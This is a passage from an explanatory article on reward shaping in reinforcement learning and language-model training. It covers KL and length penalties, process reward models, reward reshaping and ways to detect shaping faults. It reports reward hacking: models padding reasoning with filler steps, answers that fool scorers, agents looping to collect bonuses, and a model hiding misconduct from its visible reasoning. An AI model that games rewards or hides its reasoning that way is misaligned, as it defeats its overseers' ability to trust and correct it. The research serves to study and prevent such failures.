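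The right length penalty can also change during training. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that a fixed penalty can't adapt as the model's reasoning improves, and they instead use the Lagrangian method to enforce a length limit. Length penalties can have side effects, such as the more confident tone that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

### The KL penalty

The remaining common term penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as the average of

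reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where KL is the divergence between the two and β is a fixed weight. Programs often charge this penalty token by token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the model pays β × log 4, or about 1.39β, each time it writes that token. It gets a refund for tokens that have become less likely.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives as

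π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability the reference model assigns to answer y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are correct, 1% have a flaw that fools the scorer, and 79% are plainly wrong.

If an automatic check gives 1 to both correct and flawed answers and 0 to the rest, the formula multiplies the probability of both accepted kinds by the same factor, so correct answers still outnumber flawed ones by 20 to 1, however small β is. If a learned reward model instead gives 1 to correct answers and 2 to flawed ones, flawed answers outnumber correct ones by about 1,100 to 1 when β = 0.1. When β = 1, only about 5% of answers are flawed, but just 39% are correct, because the penalty also limits the increase in correct answers.

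This helps explain a current dispute about whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* dropped it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *UloRL* (2025) followed. *DAPO*'s step-by-step comparison doesn't measure the effect of dropping the penalty, though the recipe clearly works without it. Both recipes score answers by automatic checks, so the model has less to gain from the kind of flawed answer that a reward model would overrate.

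Even developers who keep the penalty often let the model change a lot. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, or about 26 times over R1-Zero's training. Kimi's developers penalized divergence from the previous round's model. In both cases, the penalty slows the model's change without keeping it close to the original model.

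Even with an automatic check, dropping the penalty has a less obvious drawback, because every mixture of accepted answers then scores equally well, including one made up entirely of flawed answers that pass the check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty settles the choice by pulling the model towards one particular distribution, which, according to the formula, is the reference model's own mixture of accepted answers.

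The case for some restraint is stronger with learned reward models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the penalty weight β from 0.01 to 0.1 and found that the reward model's scores fell while another model's judgements of the answers improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the penalty no better than stopping training early, so its value may depend on the training set-up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually reducing β worked better than keeping it fixed, and that occasionally moving the reference worked better still. It suggests that a moving reference keeps the model near answers that the reward model has so far judged well.

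Critics object that the penalty addresses the wrong problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward instead. That is good advice when the designer knows how to improve the reward, but a designer who doesn't know where it is wrong may still want the hedge.

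### Rewards for reasoning steps

A reward at the end of a long answer doesn't show which steps helped, so designers train process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, and add these scores to the reward for a correct answer. The scores are learned, but designers hand-code the rule for combining them, and the obvious rule, addition, works badly.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. The model learned to write many tiny steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Six steps like these earn more than a correct answer. Later in training, some steps were just a single word or an emoji, and one padded answer scored 146 in total.

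A small charge per step doesn't solve this, because a filler step still pays if its score exceeds the charge. In tests with artificial padding, Gao and colleagues found that both a charge per step and dividing the reward by length could still favour repetitive answers over correct ones. They proposed two other rules. If p_k is the score of step k, the rule called Clip pays

min(p_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.6 costs 0.3, so no amount of padding can earn a positive reward. The other rule, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores, p_k − p_(k+1), except that the last step earns nothing and the one before it earns its full score. For an answer with four steps, the total is

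(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + p₃ = p₁

The terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so extra steps can't raise the total. That method's guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't hold exactly here, because the remainder, p₁, depends on the first step the model writes. But p₁ is at most 1, while a correct answer earns 5.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
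| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, before the model's performance collapsed. The best version beat the plain reward by less than a point, but Gao and colleagues found gains on nearly every measure across six models. Preventing the collapse improved results more than the step scores did.

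In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) made step rewards more effective by rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If a solver would succeed 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. Restating the question usually earns about 0 because it doesn't change the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues link this idea to potential functions.

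If the solver is the model in training, the step rewards add nothing, because the training algorithm already estimates the same differences from the final rewards. A very strong solver succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one almost never does, so in both cases the chance of success barely changes at most steps. A solver of intermediate strength works best, and Setlur and colleagues found that it can be weaker than the model being trained.

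Over a whole answer, the changes in the solver's chance of success add up to the final result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus its chance at the start, because the values in between cancel. If the algorithm also credited each step with all later changes, the bonuses would be useless, since they would only rescale the reward for a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own change, which gives the model new information but also biases it towards steps that suit the solver. In their experiments, the method needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with a reward model that scored only the final answer, and it was over 6% more accurate.

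Later work confirms that padding is a general problem. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two earlier kinds of step reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became repetitive. A version that tied each step's reward to the final outcome avoided these problems. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) found that step rewards also rose without better results in diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole text instead of writing it from left to right.

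*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. An answer then scores only as high as its weakest step, so adding high-scoring filler can't raise its score. With this rule, training on step rewards matched the results of training on automatically checked answers in 30% as many training steps. But according to the paper, current process reward models still can't recognise endless repetition as bad, and no rule for combining scores can fully make up for that.

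Some designers add a penalty for each trick they find models using. In an example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to a problem is 117. The reward is 1 for 117 and 0.6 for the near miss 118, while other answers earn partial credit for progress. Because models tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit, the designers subtract 0.3 from answers that repeat steps without reaching 117. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cautions that every added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit, and that this exploitation now extends to the written reasoning. A model penalized for how its reasoning looks can continue its misconduct while no longer showing signs of it there.

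### Reshaping a learned reward

A designer can also change how training uses the reward model's scores without changing the reward model itself. DeepSeek had seen a model's coding performance fall while the reward model's score kept rising, so it used rewards for human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Fu and colleagues put the score through a curve that flattens out:

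new reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for a reference answer from the starting model. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 1 point higher gets 0.73, and one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.95. Going from 3 to 10 points higher adds less than 0.05, so training does little to push the model toward the extreme scores that are most likely to be errors. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference.

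This deliberately changes which policy is best, so it is not potential-based shaping. A model whose answers are always 2 points better than the reference gets 0.88. A model whose answers are 10 points better half the time and equal to the reference the other half gets 0.75, although its average raw score is much higher.

Fu and colleagues compared this method with the raw reward and seven other remedies. They used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on about 33,000 examples, and had a larger language model judge the results. For some of the methods, the table shows win rates against the starting model, corrected for answer length, and, in the last column, scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

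| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Reward model averaged from five others | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Flattening curve | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though it limits each reward, perhaps because its limits rise with the average score. Simple rescaling did nearly as well as the curve, so the evidence is stronger for limiting rewards than for using this particular curve.

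The raw reward looks so bad partly because Fu and colleagues tested every model after a full pass through the data, when the model trained on the raw reward had already collapsed. They acknowledge that the curve does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the designer no longer has to stop training at the right moment.

In further tests with four models, the curve prevented collapses in three, but the fourth, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse with the raw reward either. The curve also helped less with GRPO than with PPO. GRPO has no critic, so Fu and colleagues think the curve works partly by keeping the critic's predictions stable. Two of them also judged 200 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's answer in 70% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. They checked only a model trained with the curve, so the comparison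 with other methods still relies on automatic judges.

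## How can a designer keep a shaping term's benefit and limit its harm?

A designer can fade the shaping term out, let the training program learn how much weight to give it, apply it only when the agent performs the task well, or convert it into potential-based form. These methods are meant for a term that helps a beginner but may mislead a better agent. Any of them can fail, so the designer still has to test the result.

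### Fading the term out

Suppose the designer of the ten-step corridor starts with a bonus of 0.1 for each step right and lowers it evenly to zero over 1,000 episodes. Shuttling is better than going to the goal while the bonus is above 0.0205, or for about the first 795 episodes. A strong learner may shuttle for that whole period, which leaves about 205 episodes of the schedule to unlearn the habit. Lowering the bonus faster would shorten this period, but a weak learner might then lose the bonus before it had ever reached the goal.

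Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, leave the reward alone and fade out advice about actions instead. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), learns two sets of action values. Q comes from the task reward, and A comes from a separate reward for following the advice. The agent picks the action with the largest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

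where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. A fixed preference added at play can distort an agent's choices for ever, but here the distortion ends after C episodes. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner whose task values never included the advice, so it can still find the best policy if it keeps exploring and learning.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2-by-2 grid with good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, and bad advice, which rewarded moves away from it. The agent learned the best route with either kind, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent. The gain in speed was clearer on a 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, where they tested only good advice.

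However, they chose C separately for each kind of advice. The best value on the small grid was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, but a designer who knew the advice was bad would discard it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly objects that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and withdraw good advice too early. It proposes a version based on a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best.

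The schedule also needs a time limit on episodes, because ξ falls only when an episode ends. Without a limit, advice to step left in a corridor could keep the agent from ever finishing its first episode, so the advice would never fade. Behboudian and colleagues stopped episodes on the small grid after 100 steps.

### Learning the weight

Instead of guessing a schedule, the designer can let the training program adjust the weight by its effect on the task reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

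r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's shaping term and z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The program alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on the combined reward, then estimates how a small change in z would have changed that policy, and moves z in the direction that raises the task return. This is the optimal reward problem again, except that the program searches for the reward during a single training run.

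*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a problem makes sense only if each weight has a single best policy or all of its best policies have the same task return. In the corridor, when the weighted bonus is exactly at the threshold, shuttling and going to the goal are equally good under the combined reward. Their task returns are 0 and 0.914, so there is no single answer to how good that weight is.

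Hu and colleagues tested their method, which learns how much weight to give a shaping term, with deliberately bad terms. In their pole-balancing task, the agent received −1 if the pole fell, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. A helpful term added 0.1 to the reward when the agent pushed the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning, and a harmful one subtracted 0.1 when the agent made the lean smaller. With the harmful term at full weight, agents did poorly throughout. In the version with continuous forces, two variants of the learned-weight method kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, while a third reached 130. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. New agents that started with these weights learned faster and performed better in the end than agents without shaping.

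A shaping term that is wrong everywhere is easy to fix by reversing its sign. Hu and colleagues found that when the term was entirely good or entirely bad, agents learned faster with a single weight for all states than with the authors' own method, in which the weight depends on the state. State-dependent weights did better when the term was helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left. With completely random shaping rewards, the best agents lasted about 170 steps with continuous forces and 150 with discrete ones.

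Pole balancing is also a convenient test because even an untrained agent soon drops the pole and gets a task reward, though a negative one. A corridor agent that has never reached the goal gets a task return of zero whatever the weight, so the program has no basis for adjusting the weight. The method is therefore better at correcting a bad shaping term than at helping an agent find its first reward.

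### Making task performance a constraint

A designer can also use the bonus but explicitly require that it not come at the expense of the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is the error of a network trained to predict the output of another, random network, and it shrinks as a state becomes familiar. It can still distract the agent. In a small test world, objects that changed position every episode kept one corridor looking new, and agents with the bonus did worse than agents that had only the task reward.

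Ideally, the agent would have to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the task reward alone and use it as a reference. The main policy learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and α rises when the main policy earns less task reward than the reference and falls when it earns more. This is the Lagrangian method from the racing example, with task performance in place of collisions. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 per step right, α has to exceed about 3.9 before going to the goal beats shuttling.

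On 61 Atari games, an agent with a fixed weight on the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one trained on the game score alone. The constrained agent had a 65% chance of outscoring the score-only agent, and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, much as it would with a fade, but in some it fell, so a single schedule would not have suited both kinds of game. In *Carnival*, where α fell, the score jumped late in training as the bonus became more important.

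The constrained agent's advantage was mainly in games where the bonus hurt performance. In games where the bonus helped, it did about as well as agents with the bonus alone. The gains were also less consistent in preliminary tests with a different exploration bonus.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, change the reference policy. In many robot tasks, an agent trained on the task reward alone learns so little that matching it is no achievement. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO), therefore compares the main policy with one trained only on the designer's shaping reward. If J is the task return, H is the shaping return and π_H is the policy trained on H, the problem is

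maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The two policies each collect half the experience, and both learn from all of it.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks whose shaping rewards experts had already tuned heavily. HEPO had a 62% chance of beating an agent trained on the shaping reward alone. None of the alternatives beat that agent, including a fixed mixture of the two rewards, Chen and colleagues' method, and Cheng and colleagues' shortened horizon.

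They then asked 12 graduate students to write shaping rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two students got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. With the students' rewards, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of the runs and ordinary training averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the performance of an agent trained on the experts' reward. HEPO was significantly better than ordinary training for 9 of the 12 rewards.

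Potential-based shaping scored 0 with the students' rewards and was no better than the task reward alone on the 29 tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee "rarely holds in practice", but the guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns. They also used the shaping reward itself as the potential. A reward for one step can be a poor estimate of how good a state is, because it may include terms such as a penalty for large movements.

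HEPO's constraint can also be too weak. In the corridor with the 0.1 bonus, an agent trained only on the bonus shuttles for ever and has a task return of 0. Every policy does at least that well, so HEPO's objective still favours shuttling. A reference policy trained on the task reward would rule out shuttling, but only if that policy had found the goal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, and that training two policies may take too much memory for large language models.

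### Converting a bonus into potential-based form

Potential-based shaping needs no schedule or reference policy, but many useful bonuses don't have the form it requires. Lee and colleagues cite potential-based methods including one by Forbes and Roberts (2024) for intrinsic motivation, the family of bonuses that includes curiosity.

The algebra of a simple conversion is short. Let f(t) be any bonus at step t. Start with a potential of 0 and update it by

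Φ(t + 1) = [Φ(t) + f(t)] / γ

Then γΦ(t + 1) − Φ(t) = f(t), so the agent receives its original bonus on every step before the last. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent receives a penalty equal to all the bonuses it has collected, scaled up to offset discounting. The discounted total of the bonuses and the penalty is zero for every route, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. This holds only if the episode ends, because an agent that shuttles forever never receives the penalty.

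However, the repayment can make the reward for reaching the goal small or even negative. An agent that walks straight along the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 owes 0.947 by cell 9, so entering the goal brings 0.053 instead of 1. An agent that chooses left or right at random takes about 55 rightward steps before it reaches the goal. By then it owes more than 5, so its first success brings a large negative reward. An agent also can't predict the repayment unless it can observe how much it owes.

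An earlier conversion, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, learned a potential from the designer's bonus during training. They claimed that if the potential started at zero, the agent could ignore it when choosing actions. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong because the learned action values are too low by the current potential, not the initial one. The agent therefore has to add the current potential back when it chooses. Without this correction, an agent with bad advice never settled on the shortest route across the 2-by-2 grid, even with much more exploration. The correction restored the guarantee, and the agent did settle on the shortest route, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

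### Shaping terms written by language models

Designers increasingly ask a language model to write the shaping term. Eureka (2024) has a model write reward functions as code, tests hundreds of them in parallel simulations and improves them through evolutionary search. This finds rewards that work but gives little insight into why the others fail. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines such failures in MiniGrid tasks like finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

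They found two common problems. Sometimes the model got something wrong about the program it was writing for, such as what a variable meant. In other cases, the agent could keep collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. Suppose the shaping term is meant to give 0.2 once, when the agent picks up the key, but the model's code gives 0.2 on every step while the agent holds it. With γ = 0.99, holding the key for 100 steps gives a total discounted reward of about 12.7.

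Wang and colleagues therefore train an agent briefly, check for signs of these problems and ask the model to revise its code, up to three times. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the reward code, this raised the success rate in the larger key-and-door task from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. In another task, the success rate was 86.7% after revision and 31.2% when the model wrote the code only once.

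These numbers are weaker evidence for revision itself than they appear, because the revised rewards also came with better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the single attempt the same instructions and warnings, revision had no significant advantage in any of six comparisons, across three models and two tasks, after correction for multiple tests. Using four calls to write a set of rewards was also competitive, which is plausible given how much the rewards varied. In the larger key-and-door task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards and only 0.3 points between training runs, so testing several rewards there is more informative than training repeatedly with one.

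Forcing the model's output into potential-based form should remove the worst risk, but the details still matter. In the method of Hounwanou and colleagues, the language model also divides the task into subgoals, and its progress score depends on the current one, g. Their shaping term is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The terms cancel as long as the subgoal, g, stays the same. But when the agent completes a subgoal, the program adds the potential for the old subgoal and then subtracts the potential for the new one. If the old subgoal's potential is 1 and the new one's is 0, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.99. Earning a bonus for each completed subgoal can change the best policy, despite the guarantee the researchers claim. This matters because the plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the researchers' own plans. Using the new subgoal in the added term would restore the cancellation.

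*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) bases the potential on image comparisons instead of subgoals. A small vision-language model is given pairs of images from training and asked which is closer to the goal. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and a curve converts its output into a potential between 0 and 0.9. The potential drops to zero at the end of an episode, but reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for that step is always positive. Whenever the potential changes, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so each stored step uses a single version of the potential.

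An earlier method used such preferences directly as the reward, so the agent could learn the wrong task from the model's mistakes. With a potential, mistakes should only slow learning, so Müller and Kudenko can use a small, less accurate model. They report faster learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks. Potential-based shaping failed in Lee and colleagues' tests, but it may have worked here because the potential is trained to measure closeness to the goal.

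### Checks before trusting a shaped agent

The easiest check is to record the task reward separately and judge the agent by that alone. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat, this suggests the agent is collecting the bonus instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues automate this check with a warning when the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The rule gave false alarms for simulated runners because their task has no moment of success to count. The check also cannot reveal a fault in the task reward itself. The racing boat, for example, did earn a high score.

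Training without the term shows whether it helps. In a MiniGrid task with a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with a shaping reward that the language model produced in a single attempt. Training only with that reward would not have revealed that shaping was the problem. The comparison needs the same amount of training and several runs on each side, since success rates in this task varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. A designer can also remove the term from a finished agent and train it a little longer. If the task return then rises, the term was probably limiting the agent's performance.

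Designers can look for profitable loops before training by comparing the value of repeating a loop forever with the value of finishing the task, as with shuttling in the corridor. If a task has too many states to check by hand, they can train an agent on the shaping term alone and watch what it does. If the agent circles, the term rewards circling, and the designers can then check whether the task reward is large enough to outweigh that reward.

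A designer can test potential-based shaping exactly. The discounted shaping rewards should add up to −Φ(s₀) over any complete episode, and to (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s) over any loop of k steps that returns to state s. A program can check this on random episodes in seconds. A mismatch can come from clipped rewards, a potential that isn't zero at the end of the episode, or a potential function that changed between two steps, as it does when the subgoal changes in Hounwanou and colleagues' formula.

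A term may pass all the checks on behaviour only because the agent is too weak to exploit it, as with the corridor bonus and the planner that looked two moves ahead. The designer should therefore repeat the comparison with and without the term, using longer training, a larger network or deeper search than the final agent will have. If the term's advantage shrinks as computing power grows, the term was probably replacing experience, and the designer can consider fading it out. If the task return falls while the shaped return keeps rising, the agent has found a way to exploit the term that weaker agents missed. Testing at several levels of computing power is better than testing at one, but the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are a reason not to extrapolate far beyond the highest level tested.
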